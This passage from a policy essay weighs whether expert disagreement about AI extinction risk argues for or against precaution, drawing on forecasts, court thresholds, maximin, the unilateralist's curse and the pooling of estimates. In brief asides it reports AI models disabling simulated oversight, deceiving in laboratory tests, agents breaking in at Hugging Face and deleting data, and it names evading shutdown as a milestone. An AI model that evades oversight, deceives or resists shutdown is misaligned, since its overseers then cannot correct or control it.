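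Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasters to err mostly by overestimating the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons forecasters might estimate too low, because they think that those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a claim about the burden of proof, so it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

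### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

Rejecting every estimate of the risk as unreliable does not show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should do something about existential risk, but they also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A reader commented on their essay that someone who can't estimate the risk can hardly be confident that a policy would raise it. Their claim about restrictions does need a separate argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor promised for a later essay.

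The comparison with aliens is persuasive partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. Nobody has detected aliens, so we have good reason to expect no landing in the next ten years. AI companies, by contrast, openly intend to build systems that outperform people, and researchers have already seen models disable simulated oversight. Forecasters lack an established method in both cases, but they have much more relevant evidence about AI.

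If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can assign a probability to human extinction from AI, this may even help the case for precaution. McGinnis relied on *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein's book against the strong precautionary principle. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein also defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in that book, for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for such risks.

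Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if officials were to trust anyone's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because forecasting experts had outperformed specialists in earlier research. Later results have weakened this supporting claim, since the superforecasters have shown no clear advantage in the tournament so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong against an official who uses a survey median of 5% in a calculation as if it were an accident rate, but weaker against one who uses forecasts to learn which developments would make experts more or less worried. They approve of forecasting AI milestones, and some milestones, such as the ability to evade shutdown, are steps towards catastrophe.

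### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify limits on people's freedom, and that disputed probabilities can't provide that justification. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a limit on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would have to tell the people and companies who benefit from these models why they should make this sacrifice. If it can only cite a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but can't explain the figure, they have no reason to accept the limit.

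Political philosophers developed principles of this kind largely for disputes about religion and how to live. Applying the principle to every disputed factual belief would stop governments from doing much of their ordinary work. Central banks set interest rates using forecasts that reasonable economists reject, and health ministries prepare for epidemics that may never come.

People can also reasonably object to being exposed to danger. A woman who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing her could reject a policy that lets companies take that chance without her consent. Her belief is controversial, but so is the belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restricting people is worse than failing to protect them, and many liberals would agree. But that belief is also controversial, and people who care more about safety can reasonably reject it.

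People may also accept a measure without accepting the risk estimate used to justify it. A researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand might still want companies to report serious accidents, because reporting takes little effort and the reports might support her estimate. She would need a much stronger reason to accept a ban on training large models.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts need less justification when the policy is less drastic, and they favour measures that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. On their view, a lack of consensus rules out halting AI development but still allows many milder measures. This conclusion is much weaker than the original argument's, which was that governments should not restrict AI to prevent a catastrophe until the experts agree.

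### How plausible a threat has to be

A usable precautionary rule must require more than a bare possibility of harm. Otherwise, governments would also have to prepare for an alien landing. Courts have had to decide how plausible a harm must be, and Druzin and colleagues collect several of their answers.

| Court or tribunal | Subject | What can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, 2001 | Asbestos | A "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" |
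| Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, 2011 | Activities on the deep seabed | "Plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient |
| Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016 | Electronic cigarettes | "Serious scientific information" alleging potential risks to health |

The WTO Appellate Body's wording contradicts the premise that experts must agree before a government acts. A government that restricts trade to protect health may rely on a minority of scientists, as long as it does so in good faith and the scientists are qualified and respected. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are both qualified and respected. The ruling permits governments to act but does not require them to.

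It also concerned a material that scientists already knew could cause cancer, so the minority opinion did not have to establish the danger on its own. The Appellate Body had used similar words in 1998, in a dispute over Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. Europe lost anyway, because it had no risk assessment that supported the ban. Respected dissenters may therefore be enough to justify assessing a threat, but a government still has to carry out the assessment.

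Druzin and colleagues argue that AI passes the threshold because so many leading experts are alarmed. This is a good reason only if the experts know something that justifies their alarm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the experts' forecasts are no better than anyone else's hunches, the alarm of a thousand experts would be little better evidence than the alarm of ten. Divided opinion is useful mainly as a sign that there may be reasons for the worry, which other people can examine.

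A useful test is whether anyone can describe how the harm would happen and has observed any of the steps. The alien landing fails this test, but loss of control over AI partly passes it. The deception researchers have seen in laboratories and the break-in at Hugging Face are plausible indications that AI agents can get out of control for a time, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent could kill everyone.

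Under a rule like Randall's, which ties the remedy to the strength of the evidence, this could justify inexpensive measures but perhaps not a moratorium. The careful opponent of regulation, who wanted full agreement among experts that AI poses a threat at all, asked for more than these courts have required, but is right that a bare possibility is not enough.

### Whether contested alarms are usually false

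The third argument for leaving AI alone appeals to history. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make it in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They argue that the overwhelming majority of new technologies do good and carry only modest, reversible risks. They therefore recommend an "innovation principle," under which governments encourage new technologies and deal with problems case by case.

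Castro and McLaughlin give several examples of misplaced fears. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The passports now contain the chips, which make them quicker to scan, and Castro and McLaughlin say the feared tracking never happened. They also blame bans on genetically modified crops for higher food prices and lower incomes among African farmers, and they cite research suggesting that delays in approving these crops caused thousands of deaths in Africa.

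Neither example shows what happens when experts are deeply divided about a catastrophe. Castro and McLaughlin themselves say that scientists were virtually unanimous that the modified crops were safe. The governments that banned the crops went against a consensus, so we can learn little from the case about how to act without one. The warning about passports came from campaigners and was about privacy and personal safety.

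Castro and McLaughlin also concede that precaution makes sense for technologies such as nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. They therefore need to show that AI is not such a technology. To do so, they quote two confident sceptics, one of whom said that a takeover by a conscious AI with a robot army had "no chance of coming to pass". Experts disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic, so the argument from history can't settle that question.

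The appeal to past false alarms is also hard to reconcile with the objection to probability estimates. If AI catastrophe is so unlike anything in the past that nobody can estimate its likelihood, past false alarms can't show that it is unlikely.

### The review of 88 false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a test of the historical claim, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory measures and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

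Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still inconclusive. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

The four false alarms were a feared return of a maize disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The campaign began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly one of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and set aside $135 million to produce the vaccine. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received it when it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine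 and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, his committee never really discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The main objection is that their 88 cases are not a fair sample, because critics of regulation chose them and most came from four publications. Four of these critics' 88 complaints met a strict definition of a false alarm. To estimate how often precaution is unnecessary, researchers would have to start from a representative list of precautionary measures, which Hansen and Tickner did not do.

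The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. It leaves out alarms that did damage without any regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. It mostly excludes cases where regulators overreacted to a small but real risk, which is one of the critics' main complaints. It also doesn't count inconclusive cases, some of which may turn out to be false alarms. Without the inconclusive cases, there were four false alarms and roughly thirty real risks, so about one alarm in eight was false.

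The agency's histories of ignored warnings have the opposite problem, because every warning in the first volume had proved right. The editors invited industry to submit false alarms but found none suitable. The review is still evidence against the claim that contested alarms are usually false, because even people looking for false alarms collected far more real risks. But it doesn't measure how often a warning like the one about AI is correct.

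### Manufactured doubt

If governments acted only once experts agreed, anyone who profits from a risky product could delay regulation by making sure some qualified people kept disagreeing. The tobacco industry began doing something like this in the 1950s. It only had to persuade officials and the public that scientists had not settled the link between cigarettes and cancer, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Other industries later used the same strategy against research on acid rain, global warming and chemicals that harm the nervous system.

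Hansen and Tickner report that some companies recruited reputable scientists, politicians and media experts to defend products that might come under suspicion. They suspect that this partly explains why so many of the 88 alleged false alarms were not false alarms. Acid rain is on their list because two books had dismissed the danger to American forests, but in 1996 a US government research programme found that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States.

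In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked whether the same thing could happen with AI. He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it in public for some purpose other than improving understanding of the subject. He saw reasons why companies might encourage it. They could make a lot of money from advanced AI and would want to avoid regulation. Plenty of sincere sceptics already existed, so companies would only need to promote them. And because the technology is unprecedented, doubts about its dangers could last a long time, even among researchers with no political motive.

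Baum described this as a possibility, and in 2018 he found only hints of it. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered after earlier predictions failed. Leading figures at Google's parent company and Facebook had also expressed scepticism. But no company was running anything like the tobacco campaign, and only two of the 45 artificial general intelligence projects in a survey he cites were dismissive of the risks. He warned that this might not be reassuring, because ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

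Much of the disagreement about AI seems sincere, including that between the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. But a rule that requires consensus before action would still give companies a reason to prolong the disagreement after the evidence had become clear.

A sceptic's funding doesn't show that she is wrong. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor and says that donors do not influence its findings. Its forecast about AI agents is hard to trust because of what the agents have done since it was made.

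Critics bring the same charge against people who warn of catastrophe. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes stories about superintelligence as "very intentional political work" and objects that governments now focus on speculative future systems. A company may attract investors by suggesting that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Large firms can also afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. Richards and colleagues add that limits on open models, which make sense if the aim is to prevent a rogue AI, could hinder efforts to prevent monopolies.

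These motives are plausible, but companies also have reasons to play down a danger that could bring lawsuits and strict regulation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy debates often treat talk of human-level AI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as an entirely serious goal. If the warnings were mainly marketing, we would also expect company researchers to be the most willing to repeat them. But in Field's survey, industry researchers were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, although fewer than twenty of them took part.

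## The argument that disagreement is itself a reason for precaution

Even if expert disagreement is no reason to wait, officials still need a reason to act. Supporters of precaution offer several. An AI catastrophe would be so large that it may deserve attention even if it is very improbable. Experts who disagree about what an AI system will do may not understand it. When nobody knows the odds, it may be wise to plan for the worst. And when several developers can each go ahead alone, the one most optimistic about safety effectively decides for everyone whether to take the risk.

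### How severity lowers the bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more damage a failure could do, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Price borrows part of his reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one would be worse. Courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person would be worse. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to prove more. Although there are major figures on both sides of the debate about extinction from AI, Price concludes that someone who wants to set the danger aside needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

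Simple arithmetic supports him. A precaution that would completely remove a danger is worth taking, on average, if the probability of the harm is greater than the precaution's drawbacks divided by the size of the harm. Suppose the drawbacks are as bad as losing 800 lives. The precaution is then worth taking against a disaster that would kill 8,000 people only if the chance of that disaster is above 10%, but for a disaster that would kill 8 billion, anything above 1 in 10 million is enough.

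Price suggests the same figure, based on aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The comparison is loose because a passenger accepts that risk for a single trip, while estimates of AI risk usually cover a century or more.

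If we accept Price's limit, the experts' disagreement hardly matters. The most sceptical participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of one in a million, which is still ten times that limit. Price's argument therefore depends on how bad extinction would be, and it would be just as strong if all the experts agreed on one in a million.

The disagreement matters again when the precaution would itself do great harm. If halting AI development were as bad as losing 80 million lives, it would be worthwhile only at a risk above 1%, even if it removed the danger completely. Many experts put the risk above 1%, and many put it below. Price's principle is therefore a good argument for research and new institutions, but we can't use it to decide whether to stop building AI.

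His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, had argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

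The *Challenger* disaster shows that the people in charge can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but Price chose a case in which the warning was right. He also acknowledges that it was much clearer there who the experts were.

Price advises decision-makers to listen to experts who warn them, even if the message is unwelcome. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such warnings are too rare. Its ten studies, with 5,342 participants, found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. If AI researchers behave the same way, public warnings understate how many of them are worried. This reluctance wouldn't make the warnings more accurate, though, and it should affect anonymous surveys less.

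### From uncertainty to precaution

Yoshua Bengio makes a similar but more technical argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He writes that experts may disagree about probabilities but can generally agree that outcomes as bad as extinction require special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Because nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, he wants very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that most of the reassuring arguments he hears fall far short of this.

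Bengio makes the same timing argument as the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and adds that laws and treaties can take many years to put in place. This argument does depend on uncertainty, because a government that knew when AI would match human experts could schedule its preparations.

Bengio skips a step when he says that recognising our uncertainty and following decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle". Under standard decision theory, people weigh every outcome by its probability and choose the option that is best on average, so a gamble with human survival can be justified if the possible gains are large enough and the danger small enough. Bengio therefore needs a further claim about how the gains compare with the danger. He supplies one by arguing that even doubling life expectancy would not be worth the risk of everyone dying, so it is better to "find the cure for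 cancer a bit later".

An argument from extreme harm also has to avoid becoming Pascal's wager. Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome. He adds that the losses don't have to be infinite, since AI could do a lot of harm without killing everyone. His point about probability depends on how reliable the survey is. Bengio trusts the 5% figure "to some extent", as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, and says that such figures can't drive policy alone. Price's limit of 1 in 10 million is 500,000 times lower, so it is much more exposed to the objection, because many imaginary disasters might be that likely.

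### Whether disagreement shows that nobody understands the machine

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the disagreement itself as a sign that AI is an immature technical field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that helped start the current AI boom. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, but LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine works. Their argument implies that people who knew how to build a safe machine could agree on why it was safe.

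Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it in detail. AI is different because developers train their systems rather than designing each part, so they can make them more capable every year without knowing how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who "grow" bigger and bigger bombs while still arguing about the principles behind them.

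So on this view, disagreement is worrying only when the technology is also becoming more powerful. We can test this claim against technologies that experts disagreed about and that turned out to be mostly harmless.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared this would create dangerous new ones. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The feared epidemics never happened, and companies now use the technique to make insulin. The guidelines may have helped prevent epidemics, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But it shows that experts can be divided about a powerful new technology without a catastrophe following.

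General anaesthesia is a different sort of counterexample. Doctors have used it since the 1840s, and researchers still dispute how the drugs cause unconsciousness. But doctors broadly agree on how dangerous it is, because they have counted the outcomes of millions of patients. People can therefore learn that a technology is safe without agreeing on how it works, provided that they can survive its failures and learn from them. Developers can learn about ordinary AI faults this way, but not about extinction.

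Much of the disagreement about AI is also about questions other than how the machines work. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how fast people would adopt new technology and whether the history of other species is a good guide to our own future. They could have disagreed about these questions even if they had understood every detail of how AI models work.

Expert disagreement is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that experts would be divided if AI were heading for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it were not. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% before learning of the disagreement should then raise it to about 7%. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim much more than this. They write that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

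The argument from disagreement is stronger when used against complacency. A developer who says a system is safe because the company understands it has to explain why many of the field's leading researchers don't think anyone understands it.

### Planning for the worst when nobody knows the odds

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) argues for regulating risks that nobody can quantify. He was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Tokson points out that governments already rely on rough estimates when they regulate in areas such as climate change and pandemics. When a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. His example of a suitable first step was SB 1047,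 a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis. He breaks extinction into three steps and finds precedents for each. AI already outperforms people in narrow areas such as chess. AI systems have pursued goals in ways nobody wanted. One that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. He suggests estimating a probability for each step and multiplying the three probabilities.

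This is better than a bare guess, but each precedent leaves a lot of room for judgement. Chess programs are weak evidence about whether AI will surpass people at everything, and people disagree about whether humans facing an AI would be in the same position as animals facing humans. Tokson's two arguments are also in some tension, because the better he can estimate the probability, the less reason he has to use maximin, which ignores probabilities.

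Tokson relies heavily on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. If he means the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the claim holds for only one of the three versions of the question. The next survey found a small majority across all three, but AI Impacts published it two years after Tokson wrote.

Maximin can also lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 points and another yields 15 or 5. A follower of maximin would choose the first, giving up a chance at eight more points to avoid losing one, even if the bad case has only a 1% probability. Tokson himself accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it would block probably outweigh the harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't accept this, because the rule compares only worst cases.

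The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to solve this problem in 2006. Drawing on John Rawls, he proposed using maximin only under four conditions, which the encyclopedia sets out:

1. People can't know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very unreliably.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
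4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner may not know how likely a fire is, but she cares much more about keeping her house than about saving the premium.

#### The conditions applied to AI

AI probably meets the condition about unreliable probabilities. Participants' final estimates in the adversarial collaboration ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, and nobody has a tested method for deciding who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing restrictions on these estimates, have made the strongest argument that the condition holds.

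Maximin supports precaution only if the worst outcome is unacceptable and a cautious option would avoid it. Few people would deny that human extinction is unacceptable, but an option that avoids it is harder to find. If one country stops developing advanced AI and others continue, the worst case is still extinction, so maximin gives that country no reason to prefer stopping to continuing. Only a measure that covers every capable developer would clearly improve the worst case. Discussing competition between the United States and China, Bengio makes the related point that the danger from an AI out of human control would not be limited to one country.

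People disagree more about whether the scenarios are realistic. Richards and colleagues, for example, doubt that extinction is realistic. Hopster notes that philosophers have several names for the requirement that a scenario be realistic, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Loss of control meets this requirement better than extinction does, because researchers have observed some of the steps that would lead to loss of control.

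The hardest condition to meet is that people care relatively little about the potential gains. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, cares a great deal about a cure. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were optimistic about superhuman AI, and Bengio himself writes that humanity could "benefit immensely" if people solved the problems of controlling AI and coordinating its development.

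About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay holds back AI-designed medicine that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. The delay would result in 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of a population of 8 billion. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at 20%, could easily believe that it would. The median sceptic, who put the risk at 0.12%, could not, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

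Gardiner's rule was supposed to make this kind of weighing unnecessary, but when the possible gains are this large, we still need the disputed probabilities.

One response open to supporters of precaution comes from the economist Jonathan Aldred, who interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This would settle the matter for anyone who thinks of extinction that way, but it would also forbid taking a tiny but realistic extra risk of extinction in exchange for ending all disease, and many people would take that risk.

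The other response is to make the cautious option better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including in medicine, and developers could use it to check the actions of riskier systems. If it worked, people could be cautious and still get many of the benefits of AI. But it is only a research plan, and companies may find AI agents more useful.

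The same paper claims that the precautionary principle is "mandated" when a potential harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. It cites research on more dangerous viruses and proposals to cool the planet as precedents. On Gardiner's account, those two conditions are not enough, because the potential gains and how realistic the threat is also matter. However, Bengio and his co-authors propose a fairly moderate remedy, which is to evaluate risks before taking them and to avoid experiments that could end in catastrophe.

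The condition about gains is easier to meet for mild measures such as accident reporting, which would hold back very little medicine.

#### Objections to the rule

Some philosophers reject Gardiner's rule itself. Greg Bognar argues that we don't need it, because treating all outcomes as equally probable and choosing the option with the best average leads to the same choice in the cases the rule covers. But when applied to AI, this alternative makes the probability of catastrophe depend on how we list the outcomes. If we list them as "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. If we split catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment, its total rises to 67%, although we have learned nothing. Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of error the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats the world like a casino with known odds.

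*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* generalises earlier proofs that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other standards for good decisions. His results cover cases where the probabilities are unknown or the values can't be compared, so Aldred's response doesn't necessarily avoid them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) is more sympathetic, but it justifies attention to worst cases by aversion to risk rather than aversion to unknown probabilities. If that is right, worst cases deserve extra weight even when experts agree on the probabilities.

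### When the most optimistic developer decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem that disagreement creates when any one of several people could carry out a project that affects everyone. Each person wants what is best for everyone but may misjudge the project. If each follows her own judgement, the project goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea, even if all the others think it is terrible.

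One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, and only one needed to think it harmless for it to happen. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that building a certain AI system would have a true value of −1 for the world, where a negative value means more harm than good. Five developers estimate this value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. With 20 developers, it would be about 97%.

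Real developers' errors are probably not independent, because they read the same research, use similar tests and hire from the same small group of people. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result for five developers. The last column assumes that the developers vote and follow the majority.

| Assumption about errors | A given developer goes ahead | At least one goes ahead | A majority votes to go ahead |
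|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15.9% | 41% | 11% |
| Identical for all five | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Independent, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| Independent, but all too optimistic by 0.5 on average | 30.9% | 84.2% | 17.5% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because the developers are more likely to be right or wrong together. But they also make voting less useful. If all five make exactly the same error, the vote adds nothing to a single developer's judgement. A shared bias towards optimism, which commercial rewards could easily produce, is worse because it makes both a lone mistake and a mistaken majority more likely.

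In the row with a standard deviation of 0.5, the developers' estimates are closer together, and the chance that somebody builds the harmful system falls from 57.8% to 10.9%, even though the system is just as harmful. Unlike Price's argument, which would work without any disagreement, this one gets stronger as the estimates spread out.

The developers can reduce the danger without agreeing. One way is to require a higher estimate before going ahead, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than she thinks the item is worth. If the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four developers should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. For a project worth −1, this threshold lowers the chance that anyone proceeds from 50% to about 9%. A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, stresses that the curse doesn't affect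 every kind of agent, and a commenter notes that knowing they are fallible makes agents more cautious.

Another way is to let a group or institution decide, as the microbiologists did before Asilomar. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg warn that national laws may only move the problem to a higher level, because the country that judges a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. This is an argument for international rules on AI.

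The unilateralist's curse isn't a general argument for caution, because the same mathematics applies in reverse when everyone has to agree. If a treaty on AI safety had a true value of +1 and any of five governments could block it, there would be a 57.8% chance that at least one did. The curse is a reason to prefer collective decisions to decisions by one party, whether that party wants to build something or to stop it. It does no harm if advanced AI is good for the world, because then the optimists are right.

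*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up an objection that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had raised themselves, that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past.

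AI companies seem to face little pressure of that kind, since they can gain customers and investors by moving first. The historical record also contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so we can't learn from it how unilateral decisions turn out when one mistake could be fatal.

### Whether precaution forbids itself

Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, and his objection applies to AI. A government that delays AI also delays medicines and other benefits, so people may die who would otherwise have lived. AI might also help prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic. If any possible danger is enough to rule something out, the principle forbids both building advanced AI and refusing to build it.

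The objection is a serious problem for Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. Someone could easily argue that the chance of humanity dying out for lack of advanced AI is at least that high. By Price's standard, we would then have to take the danger of precaution seriously too, which would make his asymmetry between the two sides much weaker.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticizes an unusual version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes that any risk triggers it and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the risks were very unequal.

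The philosopher Daniel Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, which for him has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find a usable version of the principle, a government first decides which harm it wants to prevent, then picks the lowest standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent.

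The table applies Steel's consistency test to a ten-year halt in the development of more capable AI.

| Harm to prevent | Evidence required | Does it count against building the AI? | Does it count against the halt? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bare possibility | Yes | Yes, since only AI might be able to stop some future plague | No |
| Human extinction | A described mechanism, some steps of which people have observed | Arguably yes | Probably not | Yes |
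| A million deaths | The same | Yes | Arguably yes, through delayed medicines | No |

The answer to Sunstein therefore depends on which harm the government wants to prevent. If that harm is extinction, and the government requires some real evidence, it can recommend a halt without contradicting itself. But if it wants to prevent any event that kills a million people, forgone medical benefits may also count against the halt. It would then have to require stronger evidence or choose a measure that delays fewer benefits.

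The consistency test also leaves out harms below the chosen threshold. A government that considers only extinction could pass the test while recommending a halt that leads to 60 million deaths. The efficiency requirement limits this, because it justifies a halt only if no less harmful measure also passes the test. If safety tests and accident reporting would protect people just as well, Steel's principle requires the government to choose them.

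Experts also disagree about which precautions are needed. Someone who expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early will think tests and reporting are enough, while someone who expects advanced systems to behave well until they can no longer be stopped may think only halting development would protect anyone.

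## How the spread of estimates and the chance to learn change the decision

Sceptical and worried experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same delay in AI development, but a government has to make one decision. It needs a pooling rule, a way to combine the experts' probabilities into one, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same estimates. It also has to consider whether to wait before deciding, since people may learn which experts are right.

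### Ten experts and three measures

Suppose ten experts give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median and mean match those of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. We convert each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 3.3%. The result is so low because the rule works with ratios. Changing one expert's estimate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the result by about the same factor as changing it from 1% to 10% raises it.

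Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A measure that costs C and removes a share r of the risk saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth its cost if p is greater than C/(rL). Let L be 100 units, and let each of three measures remove a tenth of the risk. Accident reporting costs 0.1 units, compulsory safety testing costs 1 and a licensing system costs 3.

| Measure | Pays if the risk is above | Geometric mean of odds (3.3%) | Median (5%) | Mean (16.2%) |
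|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Licensing | 30% | No | No | No |

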